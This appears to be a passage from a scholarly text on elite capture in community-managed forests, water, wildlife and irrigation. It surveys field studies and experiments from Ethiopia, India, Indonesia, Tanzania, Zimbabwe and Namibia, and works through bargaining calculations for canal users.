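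Persha and Andersson (2014), in *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes*, looked for a general pattern in forest harvest records from before and after decentralization. The records covered 56 forests and 174 community groups in four countries. They measured elite capture by how unequally the benefits of the harvest were distributed within each community.

They used a hierarchical linear model, a form of regression for data in which some units sit inside larger ones. The sample has about three groups for every forest, and groups that use the same forest share its trees, its roads and often its district office. The model accounts for the resulting similarities, whereas an ordinary regression would treat the groups as independent and overstate the precision of its estimates.

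After decentralization, communities made more of their own rules, so the reforms moved some authority to the local level. The risk of elite capture was also significantly higher, and it grew over time. The risk was substantially lower where an outside organisation had helped to organise the local forest body. Persha and Andersson regard such ties to an outside organisation as a way to make leaders accountable.

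The growth in capture over time is an average, so it is consistent with the decline in Mohammed Nagar. The growth may also reflect the value of the trees, which rises as a protected forest recovers, rather than time itself.

Data from before the reforms make this stronger evidence than a single survey, which could not show whether the inequality already existed. But other changes over the same years could also have affected who benefits from the forest. For example, a new road that raises the price of timber helps a household with a truck, whoever makes the forest rules. An unequal harvest does not by itself show who controls those rules. The finding about outside organisations has a similar weakness, because they choose where to work. The comparison overstates how much they help if they prefer villages whose leaders already welcome scrutiny, and understates it if they seek out the most troubled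 villages.

The benefits of early help can also fade, as one of Tanzania's best-known community forests suggests. In the mid-1990s, a donor-supported programme helped establish the SULEDO reserve and write its rules. The reserve won an international prize in 2002 and had donor support until 2012. Magessa, Wynne-Jones and Hockley (2020), in *Does Tanzanian participatory forest management policy achieve its governance objectives?*, chose it as a likely best case and surveyed 227 people in two of its 13 villages in 2017. Few residents had taken part in committee elections or in making the by-laws, and even village committee members had little involvement. Above the committees, an "elite within an elite" of zonal leaders and their close associates was in charge. Nobody ran a comparable survey while the donors were there, so their departure may not be the reason, but strong early support did not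 prevent this group from dominating the reserve.

### Who can remove a forest leader?

An experiment in Ethiopia avoids the problem of outsiders choosing where to work. The Adaba-Dodola programme, in the Oromia region, gives groups of up to 30 members exclusive rights to use blocks of state forest. Group leaders tend to be richer and better educated than other members, and many are religious or clan leaders. About 30 percent of the groups already had a committee to monitor the leader, but elites often sat on it, and many groups had heard nothing from their committee for years.

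Kahsay and Bulte (2021), in *Internal versus top-down monitoring in community resource management*, randomly assigned all 132 groups to four arrangements. In the first, officials of the regional forest enterprise inspected the forest and the accounts, discussed their findings with the members, and could praise, warn or remove the leader. In the second, members elected three monitors by secret ballot, received training and a checklist from the enterprise, and later voted on whether to praise, warn or remove the leader. In the third, officials inspected the groups and gave the three best leaders a public ceremony and a solar panel worth $60. The remaining groups carried on as before.

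The table shows how many leaders lost their positions and how inequality in forest benefits changed compared with the groups that carried on as before. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one person receives everything. It averaged 0.319 in the comparison groups in 2018. Figures in italics are not statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

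| Arrangement | Groups | Leaders replaced | Change in Gini coefficient of forest benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new monitoring | 34 | 1 | Comparison |
| Officials monitor and can remove the leader | 33 | 9 | −0.136 |
| Officials monitor and reward the best leaders | 32 | 2 | *−0.027* |
| Members monitor and can remove the leader | 33 | 6 | *+0.025* |

Where officials could remove the leader, forest income also rose by about $15 to $20 a month per household. This increase was more than one and a half times the comparison groups' average forest income. Sales by leaders may explain how it could be so large. Kahsay and Bulte had heard many accounts of leaders selling forest products to traders, often at night. A single log fetched about $12, so ordinary members could gain a good deal if those sales stopped.

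Kahsay and Bulte tentatively infer that the threat of removal made sitting leaders behave better. Replacing bad leaders does not seem to explain the improvement, because members gave the leaders who survived inspection an average of 4.0 on a five-point scale and the newly elected ones only 3.2. The survivors also scored higher than similar leaders in the comparison groups.

But members could remove their leaders too, and six groups did, with no measurable gain on average. The difference may lie in who was willing to collect the evidence, since the right to dismiss a leader is of little use if nobody does the tedious work of checking the books. Members of the new monitoring committees spent 99 days a year watching over the forest, no more than the 109 days spent by ordinary members.

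That result did not hold in groups that depended more on the forest for their income, where monitoring by members raised consumption. The gain was larger under a stricter definition of dependence, which left only 35 groups. Official monitoring worked best in groups that depended less on the forest, and in those with many women or a long-serving leader, whom members may have found harder to challenge. These comparisons are less secure than the main result because dependence on the forest was not randomly assigned.

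The main estimates come from interviews with about nine members per group, a small number for measuring inequality, and rely on what people said they earned. A leader under inspection has more reason to hide a night-time sale, but that would not explain why other members reported higher incomes. The finding that members' own monitoring brought no average benefit is also imprecise, because the margin of error on forest income ranges from a moderate loss to a gain of about half the comparison groups' average.

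The extra income did not come from degrading the forest. Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues (2023), in *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management*, found that official monitoring improved forest conservation, while monitoring by members had no detectable effect. Leaders under official scrutiny worked harder to protect the forest, and so did their members. Kahsay and colleagues also describe trials at six sites on four continents, where community monitoring had a modest effect overall. It slowed forest loss among Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon but had no effect on deforestation in Liberia or Uganda.

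The Ethiopian trial is about as close as anyone has come to a direct test of Ostrom's answer to local tyranny. A larger authority learned of abuses, had the power to act and used it against local leaders. But the trial did not test whether an authority would use that power in good faith. Officials of the enterprise already worried that bad leadership would undermine the programme, and they knew that researchers would measure the results. Those results also came only about 16 months after the work began. Elsewhere, a state agency may be the local leader's patron, and an inspector with the power to dismiss a leader can also take bribes to ignore abuses.

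### Counter-power in the Himalayan foothills

Pushpendra Rana worked in the Himachal Pradesh forest service for eight years before he began studying elite capture. In *Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, Rana (2014) gives several reasons why officials favour local elites. Elites can reward officials for their work and help them carry out a policy without trouble in the village, and an official who sides with the poor gives up these benefits. Elites can also call on politicians if an official refuses to cooperate.

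Rana compared three local governments in detail. He also tracked how 38 local governments distributed subsidised timber for building and repairing houses over seven years. To examine how the state regulates tree felling on private land, he studied dealings between 215 traders and 11,005 farmers in 573 villages. Studying both public and private trees was useful because elites can gain from either, through cheap timber from public trees or permits to fell private ones.

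Rana concluded that the hold of elites weakened only where the state or another outside body directed its help specifically at the poor, and where that help made room for what he calls autonomous counter power, meaning individuals or groups who constantly challenge the elites' authority. This countervailing power does not depend on an official's continued interest. Rana found that it emerges where there is affirmative action, a recognised place for people to act together, and clear property rights over the shared resource. A secure claim to timber lets people complain if they don't receive it, instead of having to stay on good terms with whoever grants it as a favour.

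This account fits the Ethiopian results fairly well, since members there seem to have made good use of their own monitoring when they had a large stake in the forest. But researchers can easily use counter-power to explain too much. If they infer it from the fact that an elite has lost power, every such loss will confirm the theory. To test the theory, they have to identify the challengers first and then check whether elites do worse where there are challengers.

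Attendance at meetings is a poor substitute for that kind of evidence. In a randomised experiment in Kenya, Sheely (2015) worked with an environmental organisation that encouraged citizens to attend a local government planning meeting. Many more people came, but the government adopted no more of the projects that citizens requested or the organisation preferred than it did elsewhere. The final allocations still departed from what people had requested at the meetings, but in different ways, which Sheely took as a sign that elites had adapted.

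Keeping elites off a committee may not work either. Wong (2013), in *Challenges to the elite exclusion–inclusion dichotomy*, points out that elites occupy several positions at once and that local institutions overlap. A landlord who loses his seat on the forest committee may still sit on the village council or lend money to the new chairman. This is a problem for defenders of polycentric governance, because the landlord can exert influence through the same overlapping institutions that give a poor villager another place to complain. Some groups would also be worse off without their elites. Balooni, Lund and colleagues (2010), in *Curse or Blessing?*, found that elites were instrumental in shaping joint forest management in the Shiwaliks, the outer foothills of the Himalayas, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse.

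### Welfare lists in Indonesia

Some economists think concerns about elite capture are exaggerated. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) measured how much poor Indonesians lose when local leaders and their relatives receive welfare benefits meant for others. They surveyed 3,998 households in 400 villages and classified a household as elite if at least two respondents identified it as a leader's household or as related to a leader's household.

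The researchers compared elite households with others at the same level of consumption. Formal leaders, who hold government positions, and their relatives were about 3 percentage points more likely to receive subsidised rice, 5 points more likely to receive a cash transfer and 8 points more likely to have free health insurance. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, and their relatives were 6 to 7 points less likely to receive each benefit, so elites were not a single group with the same interests.

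Alatas and colleagues also ran an experiment when the government extended another cash programme to these villages. In half of them, officials chose the recipients in the usual way, by estimating each household's poverty from its assets and other characteristics. In the other half, a village meeting ranked households from richest to poorest. Some of these meetings were open to everyone and others only to a handful of leaders. They found no sign of capture under any of these methods, even when only leaders did the ranking. They suggest that only about 12 percent of households received this benefit, and that a leader who might pass as someone of average means would struggle to pass as one of the poorest people in the village.

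For the older programmes, a short calculation shows why the losses were small. Formal leaders and their relatives made up at most 15 percent of the population and were only 9 percent richer than everyone else. Health insurance, where their advantage was greatest, reached 42 percent of households. Capture therefore raised the average consumption of the people who benefited by roughly

0.15 × (0.08/0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003,

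or three tenths of one percent. Most of the benefits that went astray went to people who were hardly better off than those who should have received them.

A fuller calculation gives more weight to the poor by assuming that extra money is worth eight times as much to one person as to another who consumes twice as much. On a scale where 0 means no programme and 100 means that all the benefits go to the poorest households, ending capture by formal elites would add about half a point on average. Assessing everyone's poverty with better data would add between 7 and 17 points, depending on the programme. Alatas and colleagues concluded that governments should worry less about capture and more about competent administration, including the skills of local leaders.

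In the working-paper version of *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) found that capture, where it occurred, happened when households received the benefits, after officials had drawn up the lists, so an inspector who checked only the lists would have missed it.

### Why timber differs from a welfare list

The Indonesian result depends on how rich the elites are and how large their advantage is, and both can be much greater in a forest. Suppose 15 percent of households are twice as rich as the rest and three times as likely to benefit. The same reasoning gives 0.15 × 2 × 1 = 0.3, which must be divided by 1.3 because the extra recipients also enlarge the total. Capture would raise beneficiaries' average consumption by 23 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in the Indonesian case. These figures are invented, but they may be closer than the Indonesian ones to conditions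 in a village with landowners and landless labourers.

A welfare programme also limits how much any one household can take. Indonesia's 2008 cash transfer paid about $10 a month for nine months, and a rich household on the list received no more than a poor one. Forest income has no such limit, and a rich household can use its money to take more. The central government also decides who should qualify for welfare, while the leading members of a forest group may set the price of the timber they buy.

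Andersson and colleagues compared the two kinds of income in the same places, using interviews conducted between 2010 and 2012 with 3,929 households in 130 villages in Brazil, Cameroon, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and Vietnam. Wealthier households took a disproportionate share of the income from forests. Income from outside sources, such as government support, aid organisations and payments for protecting the environment, often favoured poorer households. Since both patterns appeared within villages, it would be hard to explain the contrast by saying that some villages have worse leaders. However, villages with a more unequal distribution of wealth shared outside income less equally.

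The Indonesian calculation also leaves out what people lose when a forest is closed. If a leader's cousin takes a poor household's place on a new welfare list, the household misses out on the payment but keeps what it already had. When a committee bans firewood collection, as many of the groups Agarwal visited had done, a poor household can lose something it relied on, and an equal share of the timber decades later may not make up for it.

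## Water, land and wildlife under overlapping authorities in Africa

A village in Nkayi, a dry district of western Zimbabwe, charged its households for the upkeep of their shared water supply. Frances Cleaver found that women related to the leading family could negotiate some flexibility in the rules at the water point. A poor woman in the same study quickly paid fees she could not afford, to keep her access to water and her good name.

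A commons scholar in Ostrom's tradition could count that payment as a success. Concern for reputation helps a group collect money without expensive enforcement, and the pump needs the money whoever pays. But the same concern was a greater burden on the poor woman than on the headman's relatives. The fee book would show that she was a reliable member, but not what she went without. Critical institutionalists try to explain how such differences arise when nobody has written them into the rules.

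### How a village pieced together its water rules

Cleaver (2001), in *Institutional Bricolage, Conflict and Cooperation in Usangu, Tanzania*, offered bricolage as an alternative to the design principles common in research on resource management. In bricolage, people borrow from arrangements they already know, adapt what they have borrowed, and come to see the result as natural. These three parts often overlap. Whaley illustrates all three with Cleaver's research on Mtswirini well, in the Nkayi village of Eguqeni.

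The villagers took much of their approach to sharing the well from the nearby Shangani River, without deliberately designing a system. People there had long shared water with very little formal management. Most people could use the river on certain conditions, drinking water had to stay clean, and neighbours avoided disputes by balancing household needs against productive uses.

They also adapted what they had borrowed. The group of people allowed to use the well changed with the season, and in a drought an outsider's chances depended partly on kinship and wealth. The well had a formal committee and rules, but its members used the rules only when they helped, and did not impose the steadily rising penalties Ostrom described. Cleaver traced this leniency to the district's history. Its people had lived through a guerrilla war, forced resettlement and, after independence, the government's violent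 suppression of the Ndebele, and badly wanted to avoid further conflict.

People adapt imported institutions too. In a Bolivian community that Jessica de Koning studied, farmers accepted a forest management plan promoted by an NGO partly because they hoped it would strengthen their claim to the land. One of the main reasons they kept the plan was that it came to serve as a substitute for a land title, a use that an assessment of the trees alone would miss.

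An arrangement lasts only if people regard it as proper, so they connect it to custom, family rank or religious belief. Cleaver described a "moral ecological rationality" in Nkayi, a way of thinking that links human authority to authority in the natural and spiritual worlds. Someone who thinks this way may see a quarrel with the headman's family over a water fee as an offence against the right order of things. Whaley expects appeals to that order to favour the status quo, though he says researchers have to check this in each case.

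Weaker members can also borrow ideas to support their claims. When villagers in Zimbabwe debated whether the poorest person should pay for the pump, some argued that everyone should pay because everyone had suffered hardship. Others argued for an exemption using the language of universal human rights, which they had picked up from development organisations. People in Nkayi also cited disability or single motherhood when they negotiated payments. Flexible rules can therefore help a poor woman as much as the headman's niece, but only if she is willing to ask and the others accept her reasons.

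### Three views of Tanzania's Usangu plains

Farmers, herders and fishers on the Usangu plains of southern Tanzania deal with customary authorities, village governments, state water officials and sometimes foreign donors. Cleaver and de Koning compare three groups of researchers who reached different conclusions about whether having so many institutions helps the weak.

The most hopeful evidence comes from disputes between irrigators. Lecoutere (2012), in *Sharing Scarce Common Resources*, studied five small irrigation schemes, mapping the plots of 351 irrigators with farmers' help and then interviewing 16 people about 25 disputes over resources. She found that people generally looked for practical settlements and avoided violence. They combined parts of official policy, customary law and common practice, and having several sets of rules made it easier to find a solution that suited local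 conditions.

Lecoutere found that a person's social status played a decisive part in how disputes ended, and that people with little power could not always take part in creative settlements. She had asked irrigators to rank one another by status before the interviews about disputes, so her measure of power did not depend on who had won. Women ranked lower on average. Her method may understate the problem because it leaves out people who never dare to complain, such as a labourer with a grievance against an upstream landowner.

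Cleaver and de Koning report that Rie Odgaard's long-term research on land and water in Usangu found that customary and state arrangements worked together to doubly disadvantage pastoralists, poor women and fishers. For instance, a widow might have a weak claim under custom because the land belongs to her husband's family, and a weak claim under state law because she has no document. She can appeal to either system but may lose in both for related reasons. Odgaard's later study of Tanzania as a whole, *Land Rights and Land Conflicts in Africa* (2006), found that the main issues in land conflicts included contradictions among recent laws and policies, and existing power relations, including those between men and women.

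Cleaver, Franks and colleagues (2013), in *Institutions, Security, and Pastoralism*, traced how Sungusungu, a security organisation among Usangu's pastoralists, developed through dealings between citizens and the state. They showed that herders with little political influence chose which institutions to deal with and reshaped others to suit themselves. But state policies and economic trends continued to restrict herding, and local ingenuity could not overcome them.

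These conclusions are more compatible than they first appear. Lecoutere's schemes were in the lowlands of Mufindi district, where conditions may have been somewhat different. She also studied disputes mostly among irrigators, and official policy favours irrigation. When two irrigators argue over a turn at the canal, the authorities accept that both belong there. A herder may argue that the canal should never have taken the water or the pasture, and a skilful local mediator cannot settle that. Overlapping institutions seem to help most with disputes among people whose way of life the authorities already accept.

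From 2011 to 2016, the conservation organisation WWF used British government money to run a project that tried to bring together all the users of the Great Ruaha River catchment. It organised discussions among ministries, farmers, conservationists and others. Cleaver and Whaley (2018), in *Understanding process, power, and meaning in adaptive governance*, report that an evaluation found better coordination between upstream and downstream users, between sectors and between levels of government. Some marginalised groups also gained a stronger voice, but the organisers failed to secure much representation for pastoralists, even though they had set out to include such groups.

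Cleaver and Whaley suggest that widely held ideas put the herders at a disadvantage. Officials and donors considered irrigated farming essential to the food supply, a well-funded conservation lobby wanted to protect the river, and people commonly blamed herders for damaging it. Meanwhile, farmers kept cultivating the riverbanks, although the law prohibited it and they had agreed in the project's discussions to protect water sources. The argument is plausible, but there might also be simpler reasons for the herders' absence. They move with their animals, and they may have had good reason to distrust an official meeting. Interviews with herders who stayed away would help to tell these explanations apart.

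Higher authorities can also make local claims less secure while promising to protect them. Tanzania began formalising rural property rights in 2004. *Dispossession through Formalization* (Maganga, Askew and colleagues, 2016) describes how the G8 countries and other donors expanded this work, ostensibly to protect small farmers and pastoralists from land grabs. The same donors sponsored a large agricultural corridor for agro-industrial companies, where formalisation went ahead alongside large-scale evictions and growing conflict.

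### Who can afford another forum

Forum shopping means taking a dispute to whichever authority seems most likely to give a favorable result. Powerful states can do it too, as in the disputes over Antarctica and the deep seabed. In a village, who can reach the forums matters more than how many there are.

Suppose a landowner and a labourer disagree about whose turn it is to take water from a canal, and every forum is unbiased and gives each of them an even chance. With one forum, the labourer wins half the time. If the loser can appeal to a second forum, but only the landowner can afford to, the labourer has to win twice, and the chance of keeping the water falls to one in four. With a third such forum, it falls to one in eight. The odds would be even again if the labourer could also appeal.

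In the same example, adding a forum can help the labourer if the only existing one belongs to the landowner's brother. The labourer then starts with no chance, and one fair forum within reach raises the chance to a half, provided the case ends there. Defenders of polycentric governance usually have this situation in mind. Lecoutere cites an argument by Aldashev and colleagues that people whom custom treats badly may not even need to go to court, because a believable threat to do so can improve the other side's offer.

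Many Tanzanian irrigators could not make the threat believable. Lecoutere found that most small irrigators avoided the courts because they had no legal water rights. In Usangu, poor people often had physical problems that made it hard to travel or take part in meetings. Lecoutere also mentions research in Tanzania's East Usambara Mountains that found higher-status villagers generally knew more about the forest rules than women and poorer villagers did. A landowner with a motorbike and a cousin in the district office can find out which official is sympathetic and visit him the same day.

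Authorities also compete to settle disputes and grant access, because doing so makes them look legitimate. This competition could help the weak if it made authorities more responsive, but in Senegal, Jesse Ribot found that the national Forest Service kept seeking access for city merchants after elected rural councils gained power over forests. Its officials coerced and bribed a council president to get that access, so villagers' new power to elect the council did not protect it from pressure on the merchants' behalf.

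### Wildlife that was too valuable to hand over

Elite capture can start in national government as well as in villages. In *Patronage or Participation?*, Nelson and Agrawal (2008) compared wildlife reforms in seven countries of eastern and southern Africa. Reformers in all seven had proposed giving rural communities more authority over wildlife, reasoning that people would protect animals they could profit from. The most valuable use of wildlife was usually trophy hunting by foreign tourists. Officials who decide which companies get hunting areas can take bribes or practice patronage by using the areas to reward political supporters.

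Tanzania's Wildlife Division earned about $1.5 million in direct payments from hunting in 1989 and an estimated $10.5 million in 2001. About half the hunting areas were on community land, but local people had no formal role in running them. The state took all the revenue and passed some of it back to the districts. In 1998 the government promised communities a "full mandate" to manage and benefit from wildlife in special areas. Under the regulations that followed, a community had to meet a dozen conditions to create such an area, and its rights to use wildlife lasted three years at a time. Central officials still controlled the hunting concessions.

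Namibia went much further with a 1996 reform that let communities form conservancies, whose elected committees chose their own business partners and kept all the income from tourism ventures and hunting concessions. Within about a decade, over forty conservancies covered some 10 percent of the country, though officials still largely set the hunting quotas. Namibian officials had less to lose from the reform because drought and overhunting had left few animals on communal land, and most hunting income already went to private landowners. White landowners had held rights over wildlife since before independence in 1990, so the new government would have found it politically difficult to deny similar rights to black communities.

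Nelson and Agrawal rated the seven countries as follows.

| Country | Value of centrally controlled hunting on community land | Openness in awarding hunting areas | Overall openness of government | Authority passed to communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Botswana | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Zimbabwe | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Mozambique | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
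| Zambia | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Tanzania | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Kenya | Low | Not applicable | Low | Low |

They concluded that officials kept control where wildlife was valuable to them and few people could hold them to account. Zambia's wildlife agency had a clear incentive to keep control, because it got about half its income from hunting on community land and used the money to support unprofitable national parks. One Zambian programme was supposed to give communities 35 to 40 percent of hunting revenue, but a review of one site found that only about 6 percent reached them.

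The comparison cannot separate the effect of valuable wildlife from that of secretive government. Among the six countries that allowed commercial hunting, those rated high for wildlife value were all rated low for openness in awarding hunting areas, and vice versa. None of the seven cases therefore shows whether auctions would persuade officials to give up control of valuable wildlife. Nelson and Agrawal also rated both the causes and the outcomes themselves, and with so few countries, a different judgement about one or two would matter.

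Kenya is an exception to the main pattern. It banned hunting in 1977, so officials had no direct financial stake in wildlife on private land, yet communities gained little authority. Kenya also had the most active local campaign for reform. Campaigners got a bill through parliament in 2004–05, but the president vetoed it after international animal welfare and conservation groups opposed to hunting lobbied against it. These groups were an additional centre of influence, with their own money and urban supporters, and they helped defeat a change that many rural landholders wanted.

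Communities may lose authority over a resource once it becomes valuable. Botswana let communities keep all the income from their wildlife quotas, and its hunting industry grew from 6.35 million pula in 1986 to 59.6 million in 2001. The government then began trying to take back control, citing local mismanagement. Botswana's communities held their authority through administrative decisions, which are easier to withdraw than the legislation behind Namibia's conservancies. In Zimbabwe, the CAMPFIRE programme gave authority to district councils instead of villages, and the councils often kept much of the money, even though villagers were the ones living with the elephants.

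Nelson and Agrawal estimate that foreign donors spent between $100 million and $200 million on community programmes in the seven countries after 1990, mostly through central government agencies, but this did not solve the problem. Ostrom's answer to local tyranny worked badly here because the donors had a reason to side with the weak but little power over officials. The officials could have helped, but often stood to lose income by doing so. Nelson and Agrawal recommended more support for local organisations, open procedures for awarding hunting areas and better public information about where hunting money goes. The last two would help even if the state kept control, because villagers need to know about the money before they can demand a share of it.

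### Can critical institutionalism be tested?

Nelson and Agrawal's argument is testable, since a country that gave up control of valuable wildlife under an unaccountable government would count against it. Critical institutionalists seldom make claims that are as easy to test. Cleaver and de Koning write that the form of an institution has no simple relationship to its outcomes, and they use bricolage to explain both why institutions last and why they change. Researchers can then explain a water committee's survival by saying that its members made it fit local life, or its collapse by saying that it never fitted. Neither outcome is much of a test unless they can say beforehand what a good fit looks like.

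The accounts are also hard to generalise because they depend on detailed knowledge of one place, often gathered over years, and what matters in Nkayi may not matter in Usangu. Hans Komakech tried to map the institutional arrangements of an entire river basin, found the task too complex and decided to follow the water instead. In *Capturing Critical Institutionalism*, Hall, Cleaver and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that critical institutionalists had yet to find a way of "making complexity legible".

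A district water officer may learn from this work why the last committee failed but still not know what to do next. Cleaver and Whaley describe a dilemma for anyone planning a project. Working through powerful local people may get the pump repaired but strengthen their control over it, while working against them may make the committee fairer but leave the village without water.

Whaley developed the Critical Institutional Analysis and Development framework to make such research more systematic. He adapted it from Ostrom's framework, in which researchers examine the resource, the community and the rules, and then the choices people make. Floriane Clement had already added political economy and discourse, meaning the ideas and language through which people understand an issue. Whaley grouped the background conditions into five categories, which the table applies to the Zimbabwean water point.

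| Category | A question to ask at the water point |
|---|---|
| Physical and material world | How much water is there in a drought, and how far away is the next source? |
| Political economy | Who paid for the pump, and how did past conflicts affect who holds power? |
| Social attributes | Which users are related to the headman, and which are poor, widowed or disabled? |
| Discourse | What reasons do people accept for letting someone off the fee? |
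| Rules and norms | What does the committee require, and what do neighbours consider decent? |

The researcher then looks at who takes part, what position each person holds and what they normally do. Whaley also replaced some of Ostrom's terms with broader ones, such as values instead of costs and benefits, and added emotions as a separate element. These changes help explain the poor woman's payment, because her fear of losing respect was as real to her as the price of the water. Finally, the researcher follows outcomes back to the conditions that produced them. Each time she pays without complaint and the headman's relatives negotiate, everyone becomes a little more used to the difference.

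This partly answers the complaint about generalising, because researchers who ask the same questions in different villages can compare their answers. But the framework does not predict which category will matter most, and Whaley presents it as a guide to inquiry rather than a model of how people decide. He also concedes that it does not fully solve the problem of informing policy, because the findings are still so detailed.

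Whaley argues that Ostrom's framework could never have led a researcher to Cleaver's moral ecological rationality. But Cleaver published that finding in 2000, 18 years before Whaley's own framework appeared. His example therefore shows that his framework can organise what a skilled fieldworker already knows. Whether it also helps a less experienced one discover something new remains to be shown.

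Researchers could use the water fees for a modest test of Cleaver's account. They could record kinship, income and standing in a few dozen villages, as Lecoutere did for standing among irrigators, and predict who would get an exemption before looking at the fee books. If relatives of the headman paid less than equally poor neighbours, and the gap was wider where committees had more discretion, the results would support Cleaver's account well beyond Nkayi. If the poorest households got most of the exemptions, flexible rules would seem to help the poor more than the well connected. Either result could help a water officer decide whether to write the exemptions down.

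## Irrigation canals and laboratory games with unequal positions

A farmer near the head of an irrigation canal, even a poor one, can take water before it reaches anyone further down. But on many canals, the farmers at the head need help every year to clear the canal and repair the dam that feeds it. Farmers at the tail can withhold their labour if no water reaches them, which gives them leverage that a landless member of a forest group in the Terai lacks.

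*Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner 1993) uses this situation to study whether people in very unequal positions can govern a resource without an outside authority. It analyses how farmers at each end decide how much to put into upkeep, and how bargaining can benefit both groups. It then examines evidence from irrigation systems in Nepal.

### Why a better dam can leave the tail dry

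The research in Nepal grew into a database of 231 irrigation systems, 183 run by farmers and 48 by a government agency. Ostrom reported in a keynote speech, *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital to Outperform Agency Managed*, that 53 percent of the farmer-run systems reliably delivered enough water to the tail. Only 11 percent of the agency-run systems did, although most had steel gates and cement-lined canals.

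Two kinds of modern construction had opposite effects on farmers at the tail end of a canal. Lining the canal helped them because less water was lost on the way down. Permanent headworks, the structures that divert water from the river into the canal, were associated with worse performance. A dam of mud and wood needs frequent repair or rebuilding, and the head-enders need the tail-enders' labour for this. Where the work was heavy, farmers shared the water more equally. With a dam of cement and steel, the head-enders could irrigate their own fields first and ignore the tail-enders.

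The political scientist Wai Fung Lam found a similar pattern in 127 Nepali irrigation systems. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002), in *Unequal Irrigators*, report that modern headworks were associated with worse results on all of Lam's measures, which covered canal condition, water delivery and land productivity. Lam attributed this to the stronger bargaining position that headworks give farmers at the head of the canal.

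These comparisons do not prove that the headworks caused the trouble, because governments and donors choose where to build and may choose rivers where floods keep destroying the dams, or canals that already work badly. Ostrom's comparisons allowed for the size and slope of each system, but these would not capture every such difference. Farmers also lost an occasion to talk, because the headworks meant they no longer had to meet each spring to plan repairs. If the lost meetings were the main problem, a project could solve it by organising new ones, but meetings alone would not restore any leverage the tail-enders had lost.

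Ostrom thought permanent headworks could be built without doing this harm. She blamed projects that built the dam without first finding out who had rights to the water, and she noted that nobody consistently collected water fees from a canal's farmers and spent them on that canal. A canal that depended on fees from every farmer would again give the tail-enders something to withhold.

### Bargaining over a harvest

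The political scientist Jack Knight built a general theory of institutions on this kind of leverage in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992). He argued that rules are mostly a by-product of conflicts over who gets what, whereas many economists had explained lasting rules by their benefits to the group. In his account, people try to establish the rules that favour them, and those who would lose least from a breakdown can hold out longest.

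Suppose a farmer with a salaried son argues over water with one who will go hungry if the rice fails. Both know the richer farmer can hold out longer, so the poorer one gives way. If this happens between many rich and poor farmers, everyone comes to expect it, and it becomes a rule about who waters first. Poorer farmers obey the rule, whether or not they think it fair, because resisting alone would leave them worse off. Nobody has to threaten anyone, and an outsider may see only a peaceful local custom.

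The mathematician John Nash had published a way to calculate such bargains in 1950. Suppose two farmers can produce a harvest worth 100 by working together. If they fail to agree, the first gets *a* and the second gets *b*, their outside options. Nash's solution gives the first farmer the amount *x* that makes the product

(*x* − *a*) × (100 − *x* − *b*)

as large as possible. The two brackets are the farmers' gains from agreeing. They add up to a fixed amount, 100 − *a* − *b*, so their product is largest when they are equal. Each farmer therefore gets an outside option plus half of what is left over.

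The table applies this to an invented canal. In the first row, the dam needs yearly repairs, and neither farmer can do much alone. In the second, permanent headworks let the upstream farmer grow most of the harvest without help.

| Situation | Total harvest | Head-ender's outside option | Tail-ender's outside option | Head-ender's share | Tail-ender's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam needs yearly repairs | 100 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
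| Permanent headworks | 100 | 80 | 5 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Headworks also raise the harvest | 120 | 80 | 5 | 97.5 | 22.5 |
| Headworks, and the tail-ender digs a well | 100 | 80 | 15 | 82.5 | 17.5 |

In the second row, the farmers split the gains of cooperation equally, at 7.5 each, but the head-ender still ends up with seven times as much as the tail-ender. The third row shows how a project can succeed by an engineer's standards and still harm the tail-ender. The harvest grows by a fifth, but the tail-ender gets half as much as before. The well in the last row adds 10 to what the tail-ender could get alone but only 5 to the tail-ender's final share.

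Nash's calculation assumes that both farmers know each other's options, bargain equally well and can rely on the agreement. It also treats a unit of rice as worth the same to both. But a farmer close to hunger is usually more afraid of negotiations failing and may settle for less. Relying on the agreement is also a problem, because the tail-ender repairs the dam before the season and has to trust that the water will come later.

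Bargaining theorists also disagree about how much an outside option matters. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton contrasted Nash's split with one in which a threat to leave matters only if the person would get more by leaving than by accepting the bargain. Under that rule, the farmers in the first row would get 50 each, because leaving would give them only 20 and 10. In the second row, the head-ender would get 80 and the tail-ender 20. An outside option therefore changes the split only when it is worth more than half the harvest.

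If the head-ender could produce the whole 100 alone, the tail-ender would have nothing to bargain for under either theory, and any water sent down the canal would be a gift. The tail-ender would have to rely on the head-ender's conscience, a higher authority, or something else the head-ender wants, such as help with the harvest. Mutual dependence can also disappear in other ways, for example if AI replaces most human labour. In disputes over Antarctica and the deep seabed, a strong state may also be able to act alone and end a status quo that others preferred.

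Some actual users of shared resources have little or nothing to gain from an agreement. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe shrimp fishers in south Texas who differed greatly in skill. Individual quotas and payments between fishers were too difficult to administer, so equal quotas were the only practical limit. These would have cut the best fishers' catch the most, so they could lose by agreeing even if the group gained. In Mali and Mauritania, large herd owners, most of whom lived elsewhere, took much less interest than small herders in local arrangements to prevent overgrazing.

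Knight's theory, like Rana's account of counter-power, is testable only if researchers measure power separately from the outcome. They can do this by estimating outside options before the bargaining starts, then checking whether the rules change when a new dam, road or well changes those options.

### When one large user pays for everyone

Unequal wealth can also make cooperation easier. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group is more likely to get a shared benefit if one member has a large enough stake to pay for it alone. If a canal repair costs 50 and brings benefits of 100, a landowner who receives 60 of the benefit will pay for the repair even if nobody else helps. If ten farmers receive 10 each, none will pay alone, so they have to organise.

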